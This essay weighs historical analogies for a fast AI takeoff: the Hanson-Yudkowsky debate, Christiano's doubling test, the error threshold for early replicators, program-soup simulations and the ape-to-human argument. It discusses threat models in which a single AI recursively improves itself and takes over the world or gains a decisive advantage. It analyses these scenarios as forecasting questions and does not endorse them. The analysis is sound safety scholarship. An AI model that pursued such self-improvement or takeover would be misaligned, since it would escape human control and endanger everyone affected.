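# Historical analogies for fast AI takeoff: the first cell, early intelligence and the early Internet

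## What fast takeoff means and what a historical case is asked to show

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having a modest influence on the world to having abilities far beyond those of humans. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about how long it would last and who would hold power at the end. Nobody has observed a complete takeoff, so people on every side argue from the past. They often cite crude things that later transformed the world, such as the first molecule that copied itself, the brains of early humans, and the first computer networks.

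Each of these beginnings would have looked unimpressive to an observer at the time. The first replicator (anything that copies itself, with occasional errors that later copies inherit) was a speck of chemicals. The first hand axe was a chipped stone. The ARPANET, the Internet's precursor, linked four computers at the end of 1969. In a 2008 blog post, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined such an observer, a bodiless spirit that knows only stars and planets and sees the first self-copying molecule. He suggested that the spirit might admire the trick but still expect the molecule to "hit the walls of the tidal pool and stop".

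The spirit would have been badly wrong, and proponents of fast takeoff fear that people who look at AI's present limits are making the same mistake. Whether the past supports that fear depends on what we mean by takeoff and what we expect a historical case to prove.

### Fast, local and recursive

A fast takeoff happens too quickly for society to adjust, which people usually take to mean within days to months. Some writers call it a "hard takeoff" or "foom". The LessWrong wiki's entry *AI Takeoff* reserves "soft takeoff" for one that takes years or decades. In 2008, Yudkowsky described a takeoff lasting "weeks or hours", after which an AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

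Takeoff speed affects how people need to prepare. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) explains that a slow takeoff leaves time to test systems slightly below human ability and to involve governments, though no single actor controls the result. In a fast takeoff, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever has the first AI to take off may control the result.

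A takeoff is local if a single project or system pulls far ahead of everyone else, which is a separate matter from speed. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which the economist Robin Hanson describes the typical story. A small team with resources that are tiny on a world scale finds a big innovation in its AI's architecture, and the team and its AI then race ahead together. Takeoff could be fast but not local if thousands of firms sped up together within a few months, or local but slow if one project built up an unbeatable lead over twenty years. The word "foom" obscures this distinction because it combines speed and locality with a cause. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* defines it as a rapid and localized rise in an AI's intelligence caused by the AI recursively improving itself.

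The term "recursively" builds on Yudkowsky's more general notion of an optimization process, which is a search that repeatedly keeps what scores better and looks for further improvements near it. The more powerful the process, the smaller the target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. Putting car parts together at random would almost never produce something that travels, whereas engineers produce a car nearly every time. Natural selection is an optimization process that scores organisms by how well they reproduce, and human thought is another. Star formation is not, because a star that burns longer doesn't make the next star burn longer.

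Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at improving itself. Natural selection and human thought have mostly not worked this way, since genes seldom change how selection works and modern scientists think with much the same brains as the first farmers. Yudkowsky's example is an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI stores its own memories with the old algorithm, so it can install the new one in itself and start the next job as a slightly better programmer. He compares this to reinvesting the interest on a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives the same amount each year, while one who buys more bonds with it earns compounding returns.

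A loop of this kind isn't necessarily fast. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) points out that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. Someone who expects this one to do so needs to argue that it is strong enough, as well as that it exists.

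### Two ways to measure suddenness

"Too quick for society to adjust to" is a loose standard. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a slow takeoff, proposed a stricter one in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He predicted a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The takeoff is slow if that happens and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. The four-year interval has to be complete first because any four years that contain a one-year doubling would otherwise meet the test.

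Alexander notes that world output currently doubles about every 25 years, or a little under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So the test is whether the economy will spend some time growing several times faster than it does now before it grows faster still. Christiano thinks it will, because a slightly worse version of a powerful technology is easier to build than the full version, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would already transform the economy. Alexander reports that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

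A takeoff that is slow in this sense could still be alarming to live through. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* offers a simple model in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. Suppose human output is 100 units and AI's output goes from about 1 unit to 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300. Total output rises from 101 to 200 over the first four years, and a little growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. It then goes from 200 to 400 in the fifth year. The takeoff counts as slow because the four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins, but about two thirds of the four-year rise comes in the fourth year.

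The same test can be applied to history by using longer intervals and keeping the four-to-one ratio. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output for a doubling that was not preceded by a complete doubling over a period four times as long. The best candidate is the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC. Output seems unlikely to have doubled over the previous 24,000 years, though records that old are sparse. The growth after 1300 comes close but fails on a technicality. If the farming case holds up, an economy can break Christiano's pattern, though over millennia.

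Yudkowsky objects that the test measures economic growth, which he thinks is the wrong thing to watch. In an online debate with Christiano in September 2021, he said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI abruptly ended the human world. He thinks regulators and slow institutions will keep merely useful AI from showing up in output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when design is no longer what delays vaccines. If he is right, the test would detect a fast takeoff too late to help anybody.

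The other common measure is the size of a discontinuity, a jump far above what past progress would predict. It applies to any quantity with a track record, including the abilities of machines. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015) expresses this size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new machine now scores 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the machine arrived 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large.

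The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on how one models the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If one instead fits the same record with a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising, the lead shrinks to 11 or 13 years. When a quantity starts from zero, there is no earlier rate, so the first step counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts therefore treats such beginnings separately. The first replicator is one of them, so one cannot use this measure to size the most dramatic of the historical cases.

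A fast takeoff also doesn't have to contain a discontinuity. If each round of self-improvement were only slightly faster than the one before, capability would rise without a sudden jump, and the whole takeoff could still finish within a month.

### The debate of 2008

Most of the historical comparisons used today go back to an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* between June and December 2008. Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, drew on the study of innovation and growth, while Yudkowsky drew on his own account of optimization. They agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that long historical trends are suggestive but not strong evidence.

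In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's case, a machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, whereas people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The smarter the machine becomes, the faster it improves, and a system that grows faster eventually overtakes a slower one, however far behind it starts. If the growth advantage is large enough, the argument goes, a single computer could go within days from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky preferred to describe a threshold. He argued that if you fit curves to the history of optimization so far and then let the output feed back into the optimizer, the result is either nearly flat or explosive, with little in between.

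On 18 November 2008, Hanson wrote that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put the chance at less than 1% and estimated that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. Both figures refer to a narrow scenario. "Hand-coded" excludes computer emulations of human brains, which Hanson thought would probably come first, and "single" excludes a rapid change that many parties share.

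The second exclusion is easy to miss. In 2008 Hanson forecast that the next great shift in economic growth, whatever its cause, would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, though Alexander remembers him as expecting a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to the "fast" part of his scenario, while Hanson objected to the "local" part. When the two met again in June 2011, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, they debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favored Yudkowsky 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson 33 to 32 afterwards, but adds that the result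 probably means little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

### Four claims and one form of argument

A writer who cites the first replicator or the first humans may be making any of four claims, and evidence that strongly supports one may support another only weakly.

The weakest claim is that something small and crude can transform the world. One example is enough to prove it. The spirit at the tidal pool was wrong about this claim, and the example is most useful here, as an answer to anyone who dismisses powerful AI because nothing like it has happened before. Hanson and Yudkowsky did not disagree about this claim.

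A second claim is about how large the change would be. Yudkowsky wrote that he would compare the arrival of recursive self-improvement to nothing but the dawn of life. He added that he meant only "How large an event?" and was not extrapolating from it, so the comparison is not a forecast of speed.

It is harder to estimate from history how quickly the change would come, because that requires dates and a choice of timescale. A few million years is sudden in evolution but far too long to be useful for government planning. Cases from the deep past can at best show that something sped up relative to what came before. Inferring months or years of AI development from them requires a further assumption about how the two timescales correspond, which often goes unstated.

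Another question is whether one party would take all the gains. Hanson observed that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, while the gains from farming and industry were spread far more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to how much more easily information leaks between people. So an event can be enormous and fast for its time and still leave many winners. But speed and monopoly are connected. AI Impacts suggests that one party arguably needs a large discontinuity somewhere to gain a decisive advantage, since rivals with nearly equal technology could otherwise push back.

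The argument has the same form whichever claim is at stake: the historical case had property X, AI resembles the case, so AI will have X. It depends almost entirely on the second step, and some resemblance is easy to find. Alexander makes fun of this with an AI that must be slow because its metal casing makes it like a turtle, and another that must be fast because it is dangerous, like a tiger. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust any reasoning of this kind, but even a sympathetic reader should want AI to share whatever produced X in the historical case.

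Hanson attributes chimpanzees' lack of any share in the human success to the fact that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so an innovation in brains could spread only as humans themselves spread. If he is right, we can use early humans to judge who would gain from AI only to the extent that something similar stops one project's discoveries from reaching its competitors.

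## The first cell: a sudden start and a slow sequel

Life on Earth began with something much simpler than a cell. Nobody knows what it was, but the most widely accepted theory starts with RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. A strand of RNA stores information in its sequence of bases, and some strands also speed up chemical reactions, including the copying of other strands. Higgs (2026), in *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?*, rates the evidence that early life used RNA for both jobs as very strong, although no experiment has yet kept RNA copying itself accurately for many generations without an enzyme. The first cells came later, when membranes enclosed such molecules.

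People who expect a fast AI takeoff cite the appearance of the first cell, because there was no sign of it in the earlier history of the universe. Their critics can reply that more than three billion years passed between the first cells and the first animals.

### "The First World Takeover"

Yudkowsky gave the proponents' version in his November 2008 post "The First World Takeover", part of his debate with Hanson. The post opens with the nine billion years between the Big Bang and the first life. In that period, how common a kind of thing was depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it lasted. Yudkowsky measures a pattern's improbability in bits, each of which halves its chance of appearing. A pattern of 40 bits appears about once in a trillion random samples, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. One would not expect to find a pattern of 1,000 bits anywhere in the universe.

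Then a replicator forms. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that something picked at random from the tidal pools of all planets has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being this particular pattern. If the pattern makes ten billion copies of itself, the chance rises to 10⁻²⁰. Copying has then removed 33 of the pattern's original roughly 100 bits of improbability.

In his account, the errors in some copies mattered more than the number of copies, which together weighed far less than any mountain on the early Earth. A few of these errors made the molecule better at copying itself, and the improved variants became more common. The next errors then occurred mostly in those variants, so each round of variation started from whatever had worked best so far.

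Two thought experiments are meant to separate evolution's search for designs from the material that carries it out. In one, a small device scores how well a pattern would replicate, then examines a number of similar patterns proportional to the score. It would find the same designs as evolution while using hardly any matter. In the other, someone replaces the first replicators, which have grown to a few tons in total, with a few dozen modern cells or a roundworm. The swap reduces the mass of life but advances the search by billions of years, and a few doublings soon restore the mass.

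The worm would have suffocated, because roundworms need oxygen and the early atmosphere had almost none. A bacterium that lives on sunlight would have done much better. Yudkowsky is right that mass is a poor measure of how far a search has progressed, but a good design achieves little in surroundings that can't support it.

Hanson replied that he couldn't imagine Yudkowsky really thought they disagreed about anything important in this history. He added only that life more likely than not began before Earth did, so the quiet period may have been much shorter than nine billion years. Yudkowsky answered that he had expected any disagreement to be about interpretation or emphasis.

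He interpreted the move from no optimization to natural selection as a sharp break with every earlier trend, one that made the future depend on a handful of atoms. "In the kingdom of blind chance," he wrote, "the myopic optimization process is king," meaning that natural selection didn't have to be clever because it had no competition.

This account passes quickly over the stretch between the first replicator and its more capable descendants. A crude replicator may never have any.

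### Why a crude replicator can stall

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors, the source of improvement in Yudkowsky's account, also limit how much genetic information a replicator can pass on. This limit, called the error threshold, is the longest genetic message that selection can maintain at a given copying accuracy. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005) derives it from competition between one well-adapted sequence and its mutants.

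Suppose the sequence has L bases and copying gets each base right with probability q. A whole copy is then correct with probability q^L (q multiplied by itself L times). Suppose also that the sequence makes σ copies in the time a mutant makes one. Of those copies, σ·q^L are correct on average. The sequence can hold its place among the mutants only if this number exceeds one:

σ·q^L > 1

Below one, the mutants multiply faster than correct copies appear, and the sequence dies out even though it is the best replicator in the pool. Taking logarithms gives L < ln σ / (−ln q). When errors are rare, −ln q is very close to 1 − q, so the greatest length is about

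L ≈ ln σ / (1 − q)

With one error per 100 bases (1 − q = 0.01) and a tenfold advantage (ln σ = 2.3), the limit is about 230 bases. At that length roughly one copy in ten is perfect. The sequence makes ten copies for every one that a mutant makes, so it produces perfect copies about as fast as the mutant produces copies of any kind. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives a limit of 100 bases for the same error rate, which corresponds to an advantage of a little under threefold.

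The length limit depends much more on accuracy than on advantage. Raising σ from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit to 460 bases, while cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies it by ten. RNA viruses make about one error per 3,000 to 10,000 bases, according to *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution*. At σ = 10, that would allow messages of about 7,000 to 23,000 bases. Modern cells proofread and repair their DNA and make around one error or fewer per billion bases, which would allow messages of more than two billion bases.

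The model treats every change as harmful. If a fraction λ of single changes does no harm, the limit rises to about ln σ / ((1 − q)(1 − λ)). Takeuchi and colleagues simulated the evolution of a 76-base RNA in which λ settled at around 0.4, which would raise the limit from 230 bases to about 380. They also found that λ tends to fall as sequences get longer, so this gain shrinks as a replicator grows and needs it more. Claus Wilke cautions in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* that whether a sharp threshold exists, and where it lies, depends on how one assumes that mutations affect reproduction. Most studies assume the simple case used here.

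### A loop that is hard to enter

The formula implies a feedback loop. A replicator that copies more accurately can maintain a longer message, and a longer message has room for instructions that make copying even more accurate. This loop is one of biology's closest counterparts to recursive self-improvement because the genes in it change how natural selection works, which genes seldom do.

The same loop traps a replicator that starts out too short and copies itself too inaccurately. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics, coding structure and the information threshold* describes this problem, known as Eigen's paradox, in which a large genome can't survive without enzymes that copy it accurately, and those enzymes can't evolve without a large genome to encode them. Yudkowsky's view that feedback leads either to almost nothing or to an explosion, depending on a threshold, fits replicators below this threshold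 quite well, since they can vary and compete indefinitely without getting any longer.

*A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes QT45, an RNA enzyme only 45 bases long that comes close to replicating itself. The researchers obtained it from about 12 trillion random RNA sequences over 18 rounds of selection. QT45 can build the matching strand that serves as a template for new copies. In a separate reaction, it can build a copy of itself from that template, using one ready-made piece of six bases. Each reaction ran for 72 days in ice and yielded about 0.2%.

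QT45 gets 94.1% of bases right when it copies itself into the matching strand. If it had a tenfold advantage over its mutants, the formula would allow it about 38 bases, slightly fewer than it has. Gianni and colleagues ran a more detailed model using the measured effects of thousands of mutations, which also suggested that QT45 copies too inaccurately for working versions to stay common. They would make up less than 0.5% of the population, compared with about 12% at 97.4% accuracy, which a larger RNA enzyme has reached.

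Such a molecule might not be hard to come by. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10¹⁶ would fold into a working enzyme of this type. Since 10¹⁶ strands of this length weigh about a quarter of a milligram, Yudkowsky's illustrative 10⁻³⁰ could be far too pessimistic for a planet with a good supply of RNA. A single molecule would still not be enough because, as Higgs points out, an RNA enzyme can't copy itself while it is folded up and working. It needs a second copy or a matching strand as a template.

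Parasites, strands that get copied but contribute nothing, are a further obstacle. An RNA enzyme that copies its neighbors will also copy parasites, including its own faulty copies, and these use up time and materials. In a well-stirred pool, the parasites multiply until the enzymes are gone. Higgs illustrates this with a simulation in which strands occupy the squares of a grid and copy only their neighbors. Working enzymes cluster together and survive as long as no more than about 14% of copies carry a disabling mutation. When the simulation shuffles the strands at every step, the enzymes die out unless copying is perfect. Membranes protect cooperative molecules even better than clustering does, because a compartment full of parasites grows slowly and loses out to its neighbors. Membranes may therefore have let early replicators develop by confining them.

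*Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* describes the two main solutions researchers have proposed to Eigen's paradox. Either replicators grew longer and copied themselves more accurately in small steps, or several kinds of short replicator survived side by side and jointly carried more information than any one of them could. Both would have allowed gradual progress past the apparent barrier, but we can't tell from either how long it took.

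### When selection favors less

Even a replicator with plenty of accurate copying machinery need not become more complex. In *An extracellular Darwinian experiment with a self-duplicating nucleic acid molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and loose building blocks. After the RNA had multiplied, they moved a small sample into a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and they repeated this for a total of 74 transfers.

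The viral RNA was originally 4,217 bases long, according to *Viruses and Evolution*. Mills and colleagues found that 83% of it had disappeared by the 74th transfer, because shorter chains take less time to copy. The virus needs its genes to infect bacteria, but in a tube where the experimenters provided everything, the genes only slowed copying. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost them all and kept the stretch that the copying enzyme recognizes. It multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor, according to *Protein engineering*.

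The RNA changed in a different way when the researchers added a little ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders copying. Within 25 transfers, the RNA had acquired three mutations and become more resistant to the dye. Selection worked quickly in both experiments, but it improved only the traits that the conditions favored.

The Qβ experiment is only a partial model of the first replicator. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that this RNA did not copy itself, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme. A molecule that had to make its own enzyme could not have lost the instructions for it. But the experiment undermines the idea that replication plus selection leads to greater capability by default, because in an easy environment a replicator can get steadily better at copying itself without gaining any other ability.

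### Replicators in a soup of programs

Nobody has watched a replicator emerge unaided from simple chemicals, but programmers have watched the equivalent happen in computers. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a simulated soup with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, which can move along the program, change bytes and copy them from one place to another. Most random bytes do nothing. The computer repeatedly picks two programs, joins them end to end, runs the result for a limited time and separates them again. Because the instructions act on the programs themselves, a program can overwrite itself or its partner. Nothing in the setup scores the programs or rewards copying.

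For a long time little seems to happen. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself onto whatever partner it meets, and its copies fill the soup. The researchers detected this change by compressing the soup's contents, because thousands of copies of the same program compress far better than random bytes. Of 1,000 runs, 40% made the transition within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairings. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the first replicator arose at around epoch 2,355. For a while afterwards, some copies overwrote one another with zeros, until a hardier family of replicators took over.

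Once a replicator is established, it spreads by doubling. It typically spreads to half of a soup of n programs in about log n steps, and 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. The spread was slower when the researchers laid the programs out on a grid and let them interact only with near neighbors. The replicators then advanced as a wave, and the time they needed grew with the width of the grid. An abrupt takeover therefore depends on mixing as well as on replication.

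Even a working replicator often fails to take over. When the researchers planted one in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs. The program it is paired with can, for example, overwrite it before it multiplies. In some languages, no replicators arose on their own. One such language has a single instruction, and the shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant in which a replicator needs only 25 bytes, but still none arose after billions of executions, although planted ones often spread quickly. They suspect that the length of the simplest possible replicator strongly affects whether one ever appears.

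The 2024 paper attributed the appearance of replicators mainly to the way programs modify themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, revised that conclusion. The team built a detector for individual replicators, so they could distinguish when one first appears from when it takes over. Ordinary runs produced their first replicator after about 5 million programs, while drawing programs completely at random took 29 million. But when the team drew half the bytes from the working instructions, random sampling needed only 450,000 programs, and a further small adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Replicators still needed interactions between programs in order to spread.

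This revision fits Yudkowsky's account fairly well. The first replicator arises by chance, sooner if the ingredients are right, and cumulative search begins only afterwards. The simulations support the sudden start but provide much less evidence about what follows. In one version based on a real processor, replicators that copied themselves in a roundabout way took over first, and more robust ones that used the chip's built-in copying commands later replaced them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such a soup could produce.

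### Four billion years

All known living things descend from one population of microbes, the last universal common ancestor. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor and its impact on the early Earth system*, Moody and colleagues (2024) estimated when it lived by studying genes that had duplicated before then. They compared how much the copies have since diverged in different branches of life and used fossils to calibrate the rate of change. They estimated that the ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. It already had a genome of at least 2.5 million bases, encoding around 2,600 proteins, which is comparable to the genomes of many living bacteria.

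Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. If the date is right, genomes grew from a few dozen bases to a few million within about 300 million years, which means Eigen's loop closed early and produced a lot of growth. The date is uncertain because it is hundreds of millions of years older than the oldest undisputed fossils and depends on assumptions about how steadily genes change. Still, Higgs also allows only a few hundred million years between a habitable Earth and the first life.

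Progress after that was much slower by most standards.

| Event | Approximate date (years ago) | Time since the common ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 billion | – |
| First lasting rise of oxygen in the air | 2.4 billion | 1.8 billion years |
| Oldest widely accepted fossils of complex cells | 1.65 billion | 2.5 billion years |
| Oldest widely accepted animal fossils | 570 million | 3.6 billion years |

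Complex cells, or eukaryotes, keep their DNA in a nucleus, and all animals, plants and fungi are made of them. Eukaryotes and animals are both probably older than their first clear fossils. Genetic estimates often put the origin of animals 100 to 200 million years before those fossils, which barely changes the overall timeline.

The ability to multiply did not hold life back. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, and a single cell that kept this up would have descendants outweighing Earth in under two days. Real bacteria run out of food long before that, so a population fills its surroundings and stops growing. Someone who measured how fast the first cells doubled would have correctly predicted a population explosion, up to the limits of the available food, but the next important change could then take a billion years.

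### Rare luck or a slow planet

There are two competing explanations for the delay, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to learn about speed from this case.

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that the evolution of intelligent life includes a few hard steps, changes so improbable that each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Most planets would never complete them all. Earth, since we are here, must be one of the few that did. A very unlikely event is about as likely in one year as in another, so if several hard steps all happened before a deadline, their dates should look like points scattered at random over the available time. With n steps in a window of T years, the average gap is T/(n + 1).

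Earth's window is about 5.5 billion years, assuming that the brightening Sun makes the surface too hot in about another billion. Four hard steps would then come about 1.1 billion years apart on average. This gap doesn't depend on how hard the steps are, so one can't infer how hard a step was from how long it took on Earth. On the lucky planets, a hard step that would normally take 100 billion years happens after the same average wait as one that would normally take 100 trillion.

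In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2021) put the dates of several transitions, including the origins of life and of complex cells, into a statistical model. Starting from very loose assumptions about how long each transition should take, they concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They also said what would undermine this conclusion, such as evidence that a transition happened more than once or another explanation for waits of hundreds of millions of years.

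The early common ancestor fits the timetable less well, since the origin of life seems to have taken at most 300 million years. But if four dates were picked at random from a span of 5.5 billion years, the earliest would fall within the first 300 million about one time in five. The early date is therefore only weak evidence that life starts easily.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major change came reasonably soon after Earth's surface allowed it. Animals, for example, need a lot of oxygen, which took a very long time to build up. Complex cells seem to have arisen only once, but this may not be evidence of extreme luck. Other origins may have left no surviving descendants, or the first group to succeed may have filled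 the available roles, leaving no room for a second.

If Carter was right, the billions of years were mostly a wait for accidents, and a search that relied less on accident could have avoided much of it. If Mills and Macalady's group is right, much of the time was needed for the atmosphere and ocean to change. Organisms drove part of that change, since microbes that live on sunlight released the oxygen. But volcanic gases and dissolved iron kept consuming it, and better-designed microbes could not have removed these quickly. The dispute is far from settled, and both explanations could hold for different steps.

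### What a faster search would change

Proponents of fast takeoff attribute the delay to natural selection, which they consider a very poor way to search for improvements. Yudkowsky stressed how crude it was at the start, when life had neither sex to combine good variants nor DNA to store them reliably. He also pointed out that human thought regularly outdoes the evolution of whole species. On this view, the billions of years before animals are weak evidence about how fast engineers, or an AI working on its own design, could find improvements.

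This argument answers people who expect AI to take geological time, but hardly anyone expects that. In microbes, natural selection isn't especially slow to make a single improvement. A mutation that gives a bacterium a 1% advantage spreads through a population of a billion in roughly (2/0.01) × ln(10⁹), or about 4,100, generations. At one division a day, that takes eleven years. About 300 million such improvements could have followed one another between the common ancestor and the first animals. Microbial evolution was limited less by speed than by having no way to reach designs whose parts were useless until they were all in place. A mind that can plan might reach such designs, but it would have to be better at planning, and copying or thinking faster would not be enough.

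If natural selection differs so much from AI research that we can't learn anything about AI from life's slow middle period, then life's sudden start in the first few hundred million years is also a poor guide to how quickly AI will move. The case can only support a point about mechanism, which is that cumulative search can achieve what no amount of blind chance would, and that its arrival may be hard to foresee from earlier trends.

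The first replicator shows that something small and crude can transform the world. It doesn't show how often that happens, because most of the replicators that researchers planted in the simulated soup failed to take over in the time allowed, and a molecule that stalled in some ancient pool would have left no trace. The change was also as large as Yudkowsky claims only if we count everything that followed. A billion years after the common ancestor, life on Earth was still microbial. Photosynthesis, complex cells and animals each added something that the first replicator did not contain, so we can't judge its power at the time by its eventual importance.

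The first cell is mixed evidence for a fast takeoff, even by the standards of evolution. Replicators can fill a pool very quickly, and the step from short molecules to cells was apparently fast compared with what came after. Yet after the strongest feedback loop in early biology, between accurate copying and longer genomes, life remained microbial for billions of years. By then the main obstacle was something other than copying accuracy, and more accurate copying could not remove it. A similar loop in AI could also run quickly until something outside it, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take, limited its speed.

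All life shares one ancestor, which looks like the clearest case of a single winner, but its line could have taken hundreds of millions of years to outlast the others, with many competitors alive for most of that time. Moody and colleagues found signs that this ancestor already had defenses against viruses and lived in an established community of other microbes. Its relatives' lines died out later, at unknown dates, perhaps because useful traits passed too rarely between them.

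## From apes to humans: the argument that small changes in brains brought a sudden gain

Humans are a more recent and better documented case than the first cell. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six or seven million years ago, and for nearly all the time since, they were uncommon animals with a few simple tools. Today there are more than eight billion humans and, at most, a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. People who expect a fast takeoff conclude that a modest improvement in brains made humans far more powerful, and that a modest improvement in AI could have a similar effect.

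### "Surprised by Brains"

In his November 2008 blog post *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky presents this case as an imagined argument between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligent being. They are discussing some apes that have begun to talk. The Believer predicts that the apes will build on each other's ideas and design complex machines within millennia or even centuries, about a thousand times as fast as natural selection does. The Skeptic had in mind a speedup of perhaps 50%, and objects that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing anything. The apes' best product so far is a hand axe, which the Skeptic considers feeble compared with a dividing cell.

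The Skeptic raises two sensible objections. The first is that brains have no ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, so it is unclear how they would make anything. The Believer can only answer that they will think of a way. The second is that natural selection has to test each design on huge numbers of animals. The Believer replies that brains can use abstraction to learn from a few tests about many designs they haven't tried. For example, someone who notices that a longer lever lifts a heavier stone doesn't need to test every length.

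Even the Believer is far too cautious. Pressed for a bold forecast, the Believer suggests that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains may design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Carmakers now design cars with tens of thousands of parts in a few years.

The Skeptic then asks why chimpanzees won't do the same, since they share 95% of their genes with these apes and ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer doesn't know, but suggests several possible reasons:

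- Learning may compound as a child grows up, so that a slightly faster learner ends up far ahead.
- Slightly better abstraction may let a mind search for designs much faster.
- A brain may become powerful enough to control itself, which would create a feedback loop.
- Thinking may have a threshold, so that one missing gear makes the difference between walking and flying.
- The apes' ancestors may have started on a long series of genetic changes, each leading to the next, that chimpanzees never began.

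All of these could be true at once and multiply each other's effects, but they have different implications for AI. If a weak system lacks only one component, a single discovery could make it powerful with little warning. A long series of changes would give outsiders more chances to notice the progress. Compounding can produce a gap without any jump in design, but the gap may be modest. If two children start out equal and one's knowledge grows by 20% a year while the other's grows by 25%, the second child knows only 1.8 times as much after 15 years.

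In a follow-up post, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", Yudkowsky guessed that the series of changes was the main reason for the sudden gain. Modeling other apes' minds may have helped our ancestors model their own, which made language possible. Language may then have led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals. He argued that natural selection could have worked at a constant rate and still produced what looks like a jump. But by his own account, politics strengthened selection for wits, so selection for better brains can't have been equally strong all along.

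The dialogue was not meant as proof. When a reader asked in the comments on *Surprised by Brains* how this was not a surface analogy, the reply was "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote that reply, since another commenter remarked that "Eli freely admits" the point. The ebook of the debate omits the exchange. He apparently also wrote a further reply explaining that the main purpose was to counter absurdity bias, the tendency to dismiss an idea because it sounds ridiculous.

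One reader called the dialogue a brilliant parable about what is possible but said it had no bearing on what is probable. Another noted that the timing favors the Believer, because the story is set just as human brains appear. If the two observers had met 100 million years earlier, the Believer could have made much the same speech about some other animal and been wrong.

### The hominid variation argument

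To get a forecast out of this history, one has to say what the history is supposed to show. AI Impacts calls the usual reasoning the hominid variation argument, and it can be set out in six steps:

1. Humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees have.
2. The two lines separated only six or seven million years ago, which is about 1% of the time that animals have existed, so the biological differences between them are small.
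3. The difference in power comes mainly from the difference in brains.
4. Natural selection favored intelligence about as strongly before the split as it did afterwards.
5. Therefore, a little more searching for better brains brought a very large gain in power.
6. AI research is similar enough to this search that a little more of it could also bring a very large gain.

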